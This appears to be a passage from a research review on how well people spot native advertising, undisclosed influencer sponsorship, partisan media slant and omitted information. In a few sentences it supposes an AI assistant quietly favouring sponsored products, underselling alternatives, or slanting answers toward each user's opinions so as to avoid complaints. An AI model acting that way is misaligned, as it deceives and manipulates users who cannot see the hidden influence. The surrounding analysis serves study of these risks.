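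People who recognize a paid article tend to think less of it and of whoever published it. In Wojdynski's study, readers who recognized the ad rated the article's quality lower and were less inclined to share it. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, those who recognized the ad rated the publisher's credibility 3.93 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. They also viewed advertising in general less favorably.

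Oddly, readers who recognized the paid article felt warmer towards journalism, rating it 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 51 among those who didn't. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can identify imitation journalism appreciate the real thing more. But people who already like and follow journalism may just as well be better at spotting imitations. Similar doubts about cause and effect apply to the drop in credibility.

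Running a paid article hardly lowers the publisher's average ratings. Readers who didn't recognize the article as paid rated the publisher about as well as readers who saw an ordinary display ad, and they outnumbered those who did recognize it by about ten to one. A publisher judging by its average ratings would see little reason to label its ads more clearly.

### Newer experiments

Recent work has mostly confirmed that readers are poor at recognizing paid articles, but it is unclear how much recognition helps. In a 2025 study in *npj Climate Action*, Amazeen and colleagues showed the ExxonMobil article to American adults in a simulated social media feed, with or without the line "Paid Post by ExxonMobil". The 1,045 participants included a control group that never saw the article. Alison Gold reports for Boston University that the label more than doubled the likelihood of recognizing the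 ad. But people who had seen the label were just as likely as the others to agree that companies like ExxonMobil "are investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly."

Amazeen's explanation is that the labels "didn't help them recognize that the material was biased and misleading." This is plausible because a reader who knows who paid for an article still doesn't know what the sponsor left out. For example, a reader could hardly have guessed from the label that ExxonMobil's target for algae fuel was only 0.2% of its refinery capacity.

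This result doesn't show that recognizing an ad is useless. Most participants had difficulty telling the ad from news even with the label, so any effect on the minority who recognized it would be much smaller when averaged over the whole group. Suppose the label raised recognition from 10% to 25%, and each additional person who recognized the ad became 20 percentage points less likely to agree with the article's claims. Agreement in the whole group would fall by only 3 points, which a survey of this size could easily miss. A warning shown before the article did reduce agreement, so participants' opinions could be changed.

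Experiments that make people read an article may also miss their everyday defence of skipping anything that looks like an ad. Researchers at the University of Twente found that even minimal signs of advertising made people scroll past sponsored posts in mock Instagram feeds, although some participants noticed the label only much later. This defence is less useful with an assistant, because someone who has asked a question wants to read the answer.

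Readers who recognize and skip every paid article may still read news that sponsors have influenced. Boston University's (2025) description of Amazeen's book *Content Confusion* refers to new research suggesting that native advertising influences the substance of the real journalism that appears next to it.

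## Do followers recognize influencers' paid posts?

Influencers earn money by recommending products to their followers on social media. Followers choose to see these posts, and many feel they know and like the influencer. Few newspaper readers feel that way about a bank that pays for an article. Paid posts appear among unpaid ones about breakfast, holidays and children, often in the same tone. Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, cite a study that found at least 44% of posts on Kim Kardashian's Facebook page endorsed a product, mostly as part of a personal story.

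Influencers also benefit from correspondence bias, the tendency to assume that what people do reflects what they feel, even when a fee would explain it just as well. Followers who see a celebrity drinking a certain coffee therefore tend to think the celebrity likes it. Even if they are right, the post may still be sponsored, since people can like a product they are paid to praise.

### How often payment goes undisclosed

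Search engines and newspapers label the ads they sell, but influencers mostly write their own labels, and many leave them out. Researchers have to detect undeclared payments to find out how many do.

Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, measured how often influencers disclose affiliate links, which are web addresses containing a code that earns the influencer a commission on sales. They collected about 516,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest pins (images that link to a web page) in 2017. They found affiliate links in 3,472 videos and 18,237 pins. Only 10.49% of those videos and 7.03% of those pins disclosed the arrangement.

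An affiliate link is very good evidence of a financial interest, but searching for these links misses flat fees, free products and discount codes. Mathur and colleagues also looked for disclosures only in English descriptions, which accompanied less than two-thirds of the affiliate content. If the disclosure rates they reported are shares of all affiliate content, the rates for content with English descriptions would be about 16% for videos and 11% for pins.

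Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, covered all kinds of payment but had to infer it from the wording of posts. They gathered over 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. Only 773,393 were labelled as sponsored, for example with #ad. They trained a classifier to distinguish these from posts they assumed were unpaid because they contained everyday phrases such as "last night", then ran it on the remaining unlabelled posts. They estimate that 18.8% of all unlabelled posts were sponsored, so 96% of sponsored posts were undisclosed.

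The classifier did much better than the readers in the experiments with paid articles. On examples held back from training, it caught 89.2% of sponsored posts and wrongly flagged 8.2% of unpaid ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. But the unpaid examples were chosen for their casual language, so the classifier would probably flag a larger share of ordinary unpaid posts.

This matters because the classifier flagged 24% of the remaining posts, and the researchers used its error rates to correct that figure. If the real false alarm rate were 20%, the same correction would leave only about 6% of those posts as hidden ads. The undisclosed share of ads would still be about 88%, because labelled posts are so rare. At a false alarm rate of 24%, the estimate of hidden ads would fall to zero. Even when Ershov and colleagues used a version designed to undercount hidden ads, the undisclosed share was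 82%. The exact figure of 96% is uncertain, but it's hard to see how most of these ads could have been labelled.

Smaller influencers may post hidden ads more often. *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram* (2020) describes another classifier, which flagged 13% of the unlabelled posts by "macro" influencers as hidden ads and 24% of those by "micro" influencers, who have fewer followers. The researchers checked half of the flagged posts by hand.

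European consumer authorities reviewed posts by 576 influencers and found that 97% published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it, according to a European Commission announcement reprinted by ICPEN, a network of consumer agencies, as *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024). An influencer who labels nine ads out of ten isn't systematic, so the share of unlabelled ads may be lower than 80%. 40% of the influencers endorsed their own products or brands, and followers may not need a label to realize that someone profits from their own skincare line. The German Environment Agency, which coordinated Germany's part in the review, cautions in *Social Media* (2024) that the review doesn't represent the whole industry.

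Disclosure is more common where the rules are strict. In *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024), Bertaglia and colleagues found that German influencers disclosed most of their sponsored posts. Ershov and colleagues report that the same team found 88% of sponsored posts undisclosed among a selected group of 100 American influencers, and that an earlier study by Ershov put the undisclosed share in Germany between 40% and 60%. They also point out that both studies trained their classifiers on unlabelled posts without accounting for the hidden ads among them, which tends to make the undisclosed share look smaller. Even so, the gap between the two countries suggests that high rates of hidden advertising aren't inevitable.

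### What labels do when influencers use them

Boerman and colleagues showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook feed with one post, a picture of the footballer David Beckham drinking from a cup with the coffee brand Illy's name on it. The post came either from Beckham ("Starting the day with a nice cup of coffee!") or from Illy, and either had the label "Sponsored" or had no label. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the post was advertising, from 1 to 7, so the results are average ratings and not the share of people who recognized the ad:

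| Who posted it | No label | Label that the participant noticed |
|---|---|---|
| David Beckham | 4.98 | 6.07 |
| Illy | 6.07 | 6.13 |

People were less sure that Beckham's post was advertising than they were about the same picture posted by the coffee company Illy. The difference disappeared when they noticed a label on Beckham's post. Noticing a label made almost no difference for Illy's post, presumably because the company's name at the top already shows that it's an ad.

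However, the right-hand column leaves out most of the people whose post had a label. Of those 225 participants, 59% didn't recognize the label when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. Of the participants whose post had no label, 8% thought they had seen it. The researchers left both the 59% and the 8% out of their main analysis. But people who notice labels may also be better at spotting ads without them, so this comparison loses much of the benefit of assigning the labels at random.

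The result is weaker when no participants are excluded. Across both versions of the post, participants whose post had a label gave an average rating of about 5.65, against 5.52 for those whose post had none. This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested for this kind of selection and found no sign of it, but the label's average effect was still tiny. Its effect on Beckham's post alone may have been larger.

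The effects on attitude are also weaker than they first appear. Participants who were surer that the post was advertising trusted it less, and those who trusted Beckham's post less were less willing to like, share or recommend it. Boerman and colleagues conclude that noticing the label reduces sharing through this distrust. But in their full model for Beckham's post, people who noticed the label were overall 0.26 points more willing to share it on a seven-point scale, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Something else about the label, or about the people who noticed it, seems to have offset the distrust.

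The wording of a label matters on Instagram too. In *Disclosing Instagram Influencer Advertising* (2017), Evans, Phua and colleagues showed 237 students an influencer's post that either had no disclosure or was labeled "SP", "Sponsored" or "Paid Ad". "Paid Ad" made students more likely to recognize the advertising. Recognition in turn affected their attitude to the brand and their intention to share the post, depending on whether they remembered the disclosure. With about 60 students per version, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the other labels.

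Mathur and colleagues showed 1,791 Americans a YouTube video or a Pinterest pin, then its description, with or without a disclosure in wording that influencers already used. On Pinterest, about 60% of those who saw no disclosure thought the creator likely had a relationship with the seller. That share was nearly 75% among those who saw a full explanation ("This is an affiliate link and I receive a commission for the sales"), but the phrase "Affiliate link" alone had no clear effect. No wording helped on YouTube, possibly because the descriptions were much longer and people overlooked the disclosure.

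The researchers then showed participants the disclosure directly and asked what it meant. About 95% understood the full explanation, but only half understood "Affiliate link" on Pinterest and 65% understood a similar phrase on YouTube. Influencers used the short form far more often than the full explanation.

People who understood the arrangement discounted the creator's enthusiasm. About 50% of Pinterest participants who saw the full explanation thought the creator moderately or strongly favoured the product, compared with about 75% of those who saw no disclosure. But the explanation had no measurable effect on participants' own opinions of the product. Similarly, the people in Chan and Sengupta's study who saw through the flattery still responded to it.

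### Why Ofcom's teenagers did well

The most encouraging result comes from Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025), which showed British 13- to 17-year-olds who use the internet a real Instagram post in which the actress Sydney Sweeney advertised a Samsung phone, and asked why she might have shared it. In response, 73% said it was a paid endorsement. Older teenagers did somewhat better (78% of those aged 16 and 17, against 70% of the younger group).

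In the whole sample, teenagers who were confident that they could recognize online advertising were about as likely to answer correctly as those who weren't. 68% were confident and correct, while 25% were confident but wrong, so about 73% of the confident teenagers got the answer right. Among the 7% who weren't confident, about 71% did (5 of the 7 percentage points). This comparison is rough because the unconfident group is small and the figures are rounded.

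The test was easy in several ways. Sweeney is a famous actress holding a well-known company's phone, so a teenager who knows that companies hire celebrities hardly needs to examine the post. The question also listed payment as one of only three possible reasons. Participants could tick more than one, and any answer that included payment counted as correct, even if the participant also ticked that Sweeney thought the phone was cool or good to use, as 24% of all participants did. Ofcom scored its search-result test more strictly, and the same age group did much worse on it. The Sweeney test also had no unpaid post to judge, so a teenager who believes that every celebrity post is paid would have passed.

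Ofcom's separate interviews include a less obvious case. Keeley, aged 8, was showing a researcher a favourite YouTube video that tested "the best and worst Amazon summer products" when an Amazon ad interrupted it. She said "I hate ads!" but gave no sign of suspecting that the product reviews might be marketing too. Ofcom doesn't say whether anyone paid for the reviews, and a viewer couldn't easily have found out.

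### Recognizing a paid post without a label

Two studies give a rough idea of how well followers recognize paid posts that have no label. The 60% of Pinterest participants who suspected a relationship without any disclosure were right, because the pins they saw contained affiliate links. Ershov and colleagues showed active Twitter users sponsored posts with the disclosure hashtags removed, and 34% of respondents failed to identify them as sponsored.

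Success rates of around 60% and 66% are far above the 9% for labelled news articles in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, but they came from participants who were asked directly about a commercial relationship or payment. Guessing at random between "sponsored" and "not sponsored" would give the right answer half the time. Influencers had also chosen to label the Twitter posts as sponsored, and these posts may be more blatant than the ones they leave unlabelled.

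Followers can also mistake unpaid posts for ads. In a literature review for a University of Bremen working paper, Oprea concludes that consumers often do this on Instagram because the two look so alike. Followers that suspicious will catch many hidden ads but also distrust honest recommendations.

Sponsored posts do contain clues. In the Twitter data, labelled ads often used phrases such as "use code", "available via" and "limited edition", and the posts that the classifier judged likely to be sponsored were also more positive. This is consistent with the instructions brands give influencers, which often specify phrases and links to include and advise against negative language or mentions of competitors. A follower who knows this can be suspicious of a discount code or a review with no complaints, but someone who doesn't know that the code earns the influencer money may see it as a favour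 to followers.

People know even less about how an assistant might come to favour a product, and its recommendation needn't include a code or a link. The classifier also learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled ads, while a follower sees a few posts at a time and rarely finds out which were paid.

Followers who do become suspicious can complain, and Ershov and colleagues report that the FTC learns about new cases of undisclosed advertising mainly from consumer complaints. They point out that complaints may expose popular influencers but are much less likely to catch those with smaller audiences, who hid more ads in the Instagram study. Complaints would be an even weaker check on an assistant that steers people in private conversations, because usually only one person sees each conversation.

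## Do people see slant in the news, or only slant against their own side?

An article is an ad if a sponsor paid for it, but no similar fact settles whether an article is slanted. A report that gives two opponents equal space looks balanced, but if one of them is plainly wrong, it favours that one. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes this kind of bias as hard to identify because it looks like neutrality. Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022), in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, accept that no sharp line separates biased from balanced reporting.

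Even experts often disagree about whether a sentence is biased. Five trained media experts labelled 3,700 sentences from American news outlets as biased or not, for a dataset used in *Enhancing media literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, which was higher than for earlier datasets.

Researchers can study slant without first agreeing on what is neutral. They can show the same report to people on opposite sides of a dispute, put different outlets' names on it, hide the name so that people have only the text to judge, or combine ratings from a panel with equal numbers from each side. These methods show how far people's judgements depend on something other than the text, but not how slanted a report really is.

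### The same broadcasts seem hostile to both sides

In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps there. Much of the news coverage concerned how far Israel was responsible. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. All of them saw the same six segments, and then gave these average answers:

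| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

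Each side thought the broadcasts favoured the other, which researchers now call the hostile media effect. The two sides' average ratings were 3.8 points apart, so at least one side's average was off by 1.9 points or more, wherever the true slant lay on the scale.

Vallone and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that partisans judge the same report by different standards. Someone who believes the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will find an even-handed report unfair, even if they agree with their opponents about what it contained. The other is that partisans notice or remember different parts of it, which would explain why the two sides disagreed so much about how many references were favourable. When the researchers controlled for what students thought the broadcasts contained, the two sides still differed in how biased they found the broadcasts, so both explanations seem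 partly right.

Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab ones. They also tended to care more, so it's hard to separate the effect of knowledge from that of caring. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that informed people are better judges of slant. Knowing how news is made did seem to help readers with paid articles.

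The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, but Vallone and colleagues caution against concluding that the broadcasts were biased against Israel, partly because only the less knowledgeable neutral students saw such a bias. The better-informed ones gave answers about midway between the two sides.

These figures also show why the make-up of a panel matters. If the two partisan groups count equally, their average rating is 4.8, which is very close to "fair". If every partisan student counts equally, the average falls to about 4.0 because more pro-Israeli students took part. Even the balanced panel's average is only the midpoint between two groups of partisans, and the actual slant of the coverage may be different.

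### How large the effect is

The effect isn't universal. Three days before the 1980 American presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. But among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers ran several pilot studies in which supporters of the two main candidates rated specific articles. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few of the participants still felt strongly about the campaign.

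*The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 studies. It included only experiments in which opposing groups judged the same material on a scale from bias for one side to bias for the other. On average, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). Several tests found no sign that journals had published only the successful experiments.

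If both groups' ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.67 means that when we pick one person from each side at random, the one we'd expect to see more hostility will do so about 68% of the time. The effect is substantial, but knowing someone's side is far from enough to predict their rating.

An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim combined 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.296. Krismer criticizes its statistical methods, but the two analyses agree closely, because that correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size. Krismer found no significant difference between studies with more and less involved participants. This fits poorly with Vallone's pilot studies, although 23 studies may be too few to detect a difference.

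The effect also appears when a report does lean one way. Both sides may then agree on the direction of the slant, but the side it goes against sees more of it. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect. It casts less doubt on people's judgment than the original result, because agreement about the direction suggests that they respond to the text as well as to their own loyalties. But it implies that the people whose side the report favours are the most likely to miss the slant.

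People may overlook slant that favors their own side partly because they don't see its views as opinions. Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media Bias* cites research in which people with strong feelings about an issue thought their own side's views were based more on objective analysis, and less on ideology, than the other side's.

### Judging the report by the name on it

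Baum and Gussin (2008), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had people evaluate a news report on the 2004 presidential election attributed to CNN, Fox or a fictional station. The outlet's name strongly affected how much bias people saw. Baum and Gussin conclude that people sometimes "create" bias where none exists.

Good Authority's *Fair and Balanced Perceptions of TV News Coverage* describes an experiment by Turner that had similar results. People saw the same stories as significantly more conservative when they were labelled Fox News than when they had no label. The labels had the most effect on viewers who didn't share the network's presumed politics. Conservatives were more likely than others to see liberal bias in stories labelled CNN, and liberals were more likely to see conservative bias in stories labelled Fox.

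For the largest experiment of this kind, the polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation built a news website. Over four weeks, more than 3,000 American adults rated their trust in articles on a scale from 1 to 5 (Nieman Lab, 2018). The 1,645 articles came from seven outlets (MediaPost, *Knight-Gallup Study Finds Media Bias Highest In Those Who Are Distrustful, Partisan*). Only some participants saw which outlet had published each article.

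In *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018), Gallup and Knight found that people trusted articles less when they could see the outlet's name, especially if it was Vox, Fox News or Breitbart. Republicans rated *The New York Times* and Vox higher when they didn't know the source, and Democrats did the same for Fox News, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. Gallup and Knight conclude that people use the source as a mental shortcut, and that partisans do so most.

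Readers may distrust an outlet because they think it is careless rather than slanted. Some may also have distrusted an outlet they didn't know, and Nieman Lab's writer wondered whether people were confusing Vox with Fox.

Distrust of the other side's outlets also had little effect on what people chose to read. In a later experiment on the same platform, when partisans could see the source, an average of 36% of the articles they opened came from sympathetic outlets, 33% from neutral ones and 31% from outlets on the other side (Gallup/Knight Foundation, 2021).

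Some experiments find that the outlet's name is what matters, but Kaufhold (2024) found that partisans saw the other side's content as hostile but not the outlets themselves. The study tested how 1,332 Americans, most of them partisans, reacted to the names and content of Fox News and MSNBC, a cable channel that leans left.

It can also be reasonable for readers to consider the outlet's name. An outlet's record is evidence about its next article, and readers may learn from it something they can't learn from the text, such as what the outlet tends to leave out. Whether readers give the name too much weight depends on how much outlets really differ.

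### What people see when they rate the text

In *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Budak, Goel and Rao tried to measure those differences. They collected 803,146 articles that 13 major news outlets and two political blogs published in 2013, and used machine learning to pick out the 14% that were about politics. They paid 749 online workers to rate 10,502 of these. Two workers rated each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name.

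The workers didn't have to say whether an article was biased. They answered two narrower questions: whether it was positive, neutral or negative towards Democrats, and the same for Republicans. The researchers turned each answer into a number and averaged the two:

slant = (D + R) / 2

D runs from −1 (very positive towards Democrats) to 1 (very negative), while R runs from −1 (very negative towards Republicans) to 1 (very positive). A score below zero therefore means an article leans left, and a score above zero means it leans right.

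For their main results, Budak and colleagues used only the rating from the worker who hadn't seen the name, so each article's score depends on one person. The measure is still usable because they averaged about 700 articles per outlet. If a typical rating were off by 0.3 in a random direction, the average of 700 such ratings would typically be off by only about 0.01 (0.3/√700).

Averaging can't remove an error that all the workers share. If most of them had been Democrats who saw the news as hostile to their side, every outlet would have appeared more conservative than it was. But the ratings were unrelated to the workers' political affiliation and similar whether or not the workers saw the outlet's name.

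This is the best evidence that ordinary people can judge political content fairly, and it seems to contradict the experiments on partisans and outlet names. The difference is probably due in part to the question the workers were asked. They could say whether an article was negative towards Democrats without deciding whether Democrats deserved it, so people with different standards of fairness could still give the same answer. The workers had also passed a test of political knowledge, and most presumably cared less about a routine article on Congress than Vallone's students did about the Beirut massacre.

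The differences between outlets were small. *The New York Times* scored −0.05 and Fox News 0.11, a gap of 0.16 on a scale where changing either answer by one step, such as from "neutral" to "somewhat negative", moves the score by 0.5. The blogs were further apart, with Daily Kos at −0.24 and Breitbart at 0.17. Much of Fox's lean came from its opinion pieces, which scored 0.28, compared with 0.03 for its news reports.

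The true differences may be larger than these scores show. Workers who failed to notice slant would have answered "neutral", which pulls every score towards zero. The formula also gives moderate scores to one-sided attacks. An article that is as negative as possible about Republicans but neutral about Democrats scores only −0.5, and Budak and colleagues found that outlets mostly lean by criticizing one party rather than praising the other. The scores would also miss slant in an article that argues for a liberal or conservative policy without favouring either party.

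With that caveat, the ratings show roughly how well an outlet's name predicts slant. Workers rated about 20% of the political news reports in *The New York Times* as leaning left, 10% as leaning right and 70% as neutral, so a reader who assumes that any such report leans left would be right about one time in five. Assuming a rightward lean works much better for Fox's opinion pieces, 63% of which were rated as leaning right. Readers who judge everything an outlet publishes by its reputation will often wrongly suspect its ordinary news of slant.

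### Telling fact from opinion

Being able to tell statements of fact from statements of opinion should help people notice slant. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) analysed a survey in which 2,500 Americans sorted 12 statements into these two categories. A statement counted as one of fact if evidence could prove or disprove it, even if it was false. For example, "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" is a statement of fact, while "Democracy is the greatest form of government" is a statement of opinion.

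People sorted 59.9% of the statements correctly, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Almost half of the people (45.7%) got six or fewer right, compared with about 61% if everyone had guessed. If we treat opinions as the items to detect, the average hit rate was about 61% and the false alarm rate about 41%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.5. That is about the same as for recognizing a paid article in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment.

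The lowest score was for a false statement, that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, which only 26% called a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people called it an opinion because they thought it was wrong. If so, those people misunderstood the term "statement of fact" more than they failed to see that evidence could settle the matter. The results look somewhat better without this item.

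Mettler and Mondak also separated partisan errors from other errors. They counted an answer as favouring a person's party if it treated a claim that suited the party as fact, or one that suited its opponents as opinion. By their scoring, 26.9% of responses reflected accuracy, 28.5% partisan error and 44.6% other error. Someone who tossed a coin for every item would average about 11% for accuracy and 11% for partisan error, so both observed figures are well above chance.

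Education and political knowledge reduced the other errors but hardly affected the partisan ones. This fits Vallone's finding that knowledgeable partisans saw more hostile bias. Some partisan answers may be cheering for one's side rather than sincere judgements. Mettler and Mondak cite a 2024 manuscript by Graham and Yair that studied this possibility. Its title, *Less partisan but no more competent*, suggests that removing the cheering doesn't make people better at the task.

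Goldberg and Marquart (2024), in *That's just, like, your opinion*, asked people in ten European countries to sort six statements about the European Union as facts or opinions, and found that they too had considerable difficulty recognizing both.

### Does marking biased passages help?

In a 2022 experiment, Spinde and colleagues gave 985 people a biased liberal or conservative article and tested three aids: a warning beforehand, marks on biased passages, and a label showing the article's political leaning. According to their later paper, marking biased language and explaining why it was biased worked best, the warning also helped, and the political label had no effect.

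"Worked" here means people reported seeing more bias. Since everyone read a biased article, the experiment couldn't show whether the aids would also make people see bias in a balanced one.

The experiments in *Enhancing media literacy* address this by including unbiased sentences. In one, 470 people in the United States and Britain rated 23 sentences, with or without the biased ones highlighted, and then another 23 without highlighting. On the second set, those who had seen highlighting based on experts' labels scored about a quarter of a standard deviation better than those who had seen no highlighting. The group that saw no highlighting also improved from the first set to the second, so being asked about bias may itself make people better at spotting it.

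However, Spinde and colleagues scored people with a measure called F1, which doesn't fully separate skill from suspicion:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose 10 sentences are biased and 10 aren't. A careful reader who marks 5 of the biased sentences and 2 of the others scores 10/17, or about 0.59. A reader who marks all 20 scores 20/30, or about 0.67, without distinguishing biased sentences from unbiased ones. Part of the improvement could therefore come from people becoming more willing to call sentences biased.

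The second experiment, with 846 Americans, included a test that general suspicion can't help with. The researchers edited two articles about a much-discussed gun trial so that one had a larger share of biased words, then asked participants to choose the more biased article. Overall, 66.6% chose correctly, but most participants had some form of marking to help them. In the group with no help, 53.7% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That group had only about 70 people, so their true ability could be somewhat better, but it was evidently not high.

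Participants later marked biased sentences in an article about the launch of the James Webb telescope. Those who had earlier seen biased phrases underlined did better, while those who had seen phrases labeled as typical of the left or the right did slightly worse. Spinde and colleagues suggest that such labels may remind readers of their own political identity.

### A threshold that depends on the reader's side

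In signal detection terms, the hostile media effect looks more like a shifting threshold for calling an article slanted than a poor ability to detect slant. Suppose a reader can detect slant equally well in either direction (d′ = 1), but is quicker to suspect slant against their own side than in its favour. With a low threshold for hostile slant, they might catch 84% of the articles slanted against them, but also wrongly flag 50% of balanced articles. With a high threshold for friendly slant, they would wrongly flag only 7% of balanced articles, but would catch just 31% of those slanted their way. An outlet's name can shift the threshold in the same way before the reader starts the article.

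These numbers are hypothetical, and no experiment here measured both rates for both directions. But if the pattern is right, complaints are a poor guide to slant. A news outlet or AI assistant that treated a bitter dispute evenly could expect complaints from both sides. An assistant that slanted each answer towards the opinions of the person asking might get hardly any, because only the person least likely to object would see the answer.

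## Do people notice what has been left out or ranked lower?

Readers may misjudge a one-sided sentence, but it is harder to recognize slant when the evidence is missing from the text. Suppose a local paper reports that the mayor opened three clinics but doesn't mention that five others closed. Every sentence is true and the tone may be neutral, so readers have to learn about the closures somewhere else to recognize the slant. A chatbot can slant an answer in much the same way by underselling the alternatives to a sponsored product.

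Ranking something lower is milder than leaving it out, because people can still find it by scrolling down. But people who read only the first page of search results have in effect read a selection they didn't make.

### Averaging only what is on the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people allow for missing information when they know exactly how it went missing. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed. Participants estimated the average of the six and earned more the closer they came.

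Participants first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those that matched their guess. If someone guessed "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three.

In one task the first number was 150, so the sensible guess was "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and kept the last two numbers hidden. Someone who averages only the visible numbers gets:

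(150 + 110 + 150 + 110) / 4 = 130

But each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, since the computer would have shown anything higher. Those three possibilities average 70, so a better estimate counts each hidden number as 70:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The hidden numbers were 50 and 90, so the true average was also 110. The median answer was 120, halfway between the naive estimate and the correct one. A control group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and its median answer was 110, so the error didn't come from arithmetic.

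Across three versions of the experiment, with 224 participants in total, about a third corrected roughly accurately for the hidden numbers. Another 51 (23%) typically ignored those numbers altogether. The rest fitted neither description well. Participants who answered inconsistently from task to task also tended to give the hidden numbers too little weight.

Most people could have made the correction. Almost 80% gave the right answer when Enke asked them directly for the average of numbers known to be above, or below, 100. A hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to add up, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out. Enke concludes that for many participants the hidden numbers didn't come to mind. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no detectable difference.

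Enke told these participants the rule for hiding numbers and let them start only after they had correctly answered questions about it. Newspaper readers and chatbot users lack that advantage. Someone reading an assistant's long, detailed answer doesn't know the rule for what was left out, and is also busy reading what is there.

### Sellers who keep quiet

A seller with something to hide should arouse more suspicion than a computer that follows a fixed rule, and in theory suspicious buyers can make hiding pointless. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can choose whether to display them. If diners assume that a restaurant with no grade on display is average, a 3, then restaurants with a 4 or 5 will display theirs. The restaurants still hiding their grades are now 1s, 2s and 3s, with an average of 2, so the 3s do better by displaying theirs too. The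 same then applies to the 2s, until only the 1s hide their grades and diners know that a missing grade means a 1.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, consistent with the theory. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld information predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and those predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

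Feedback seems to have helped more here than in Enke's experiment, perhaps because an opponent's silence is easier to learn about than two missing numbers. People seldom get either kind of feedback in ordinary life. For example, a customer who never hears about a cheaper insurance policy doesn't discover the omission and so can't learn from it.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment that showed people news their usual channel had left out. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN. The 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). The researchers offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings for nearly four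 weeks in September 2020.

The researchers Broockman and Kalla explain in their interview with Picot, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they paid only people who could answer quiz questions about the programmes. These viewers got 12.4 out of 15 right on average, so they evidently watched.

The two channels covered very different things. CNN gave much more time to COVID-19 and the integrity of the election, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. Broockman told Lempinen that Fox gave its viewers essentially no information about infection rates being much higher in the United States than in other countries. The researchers told Picot that CNN was far less likely than Fox to cover President Trump's successes, such as getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to establish normal relations. They call this selective reporting partisan coverage filtering.

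The viewers who switched learned some of what they had been missing. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", but the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

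These were committed Republicans who had heard Trump attack CNN for years, and Broockman and Kalla had thought they might reject everything it reported. They learned from it anyway, which suggests that part of the gap between Fox and CNN audiences comes from information each has never heard.

Some of the viewers paid to watch CNN also realized, to a modest extent, that Fox had been leaving things out. When asked whether they agreed that "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it," the viewers paid to watch CNN disagreed more than the control group, by 0.20 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen CNN watcher would disagree more strongly than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if watching CNN had made no difference. CNN may have told some of them about Fox's omissions outright, so even this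 small change may not have come from people comparing the two channels for themselves.

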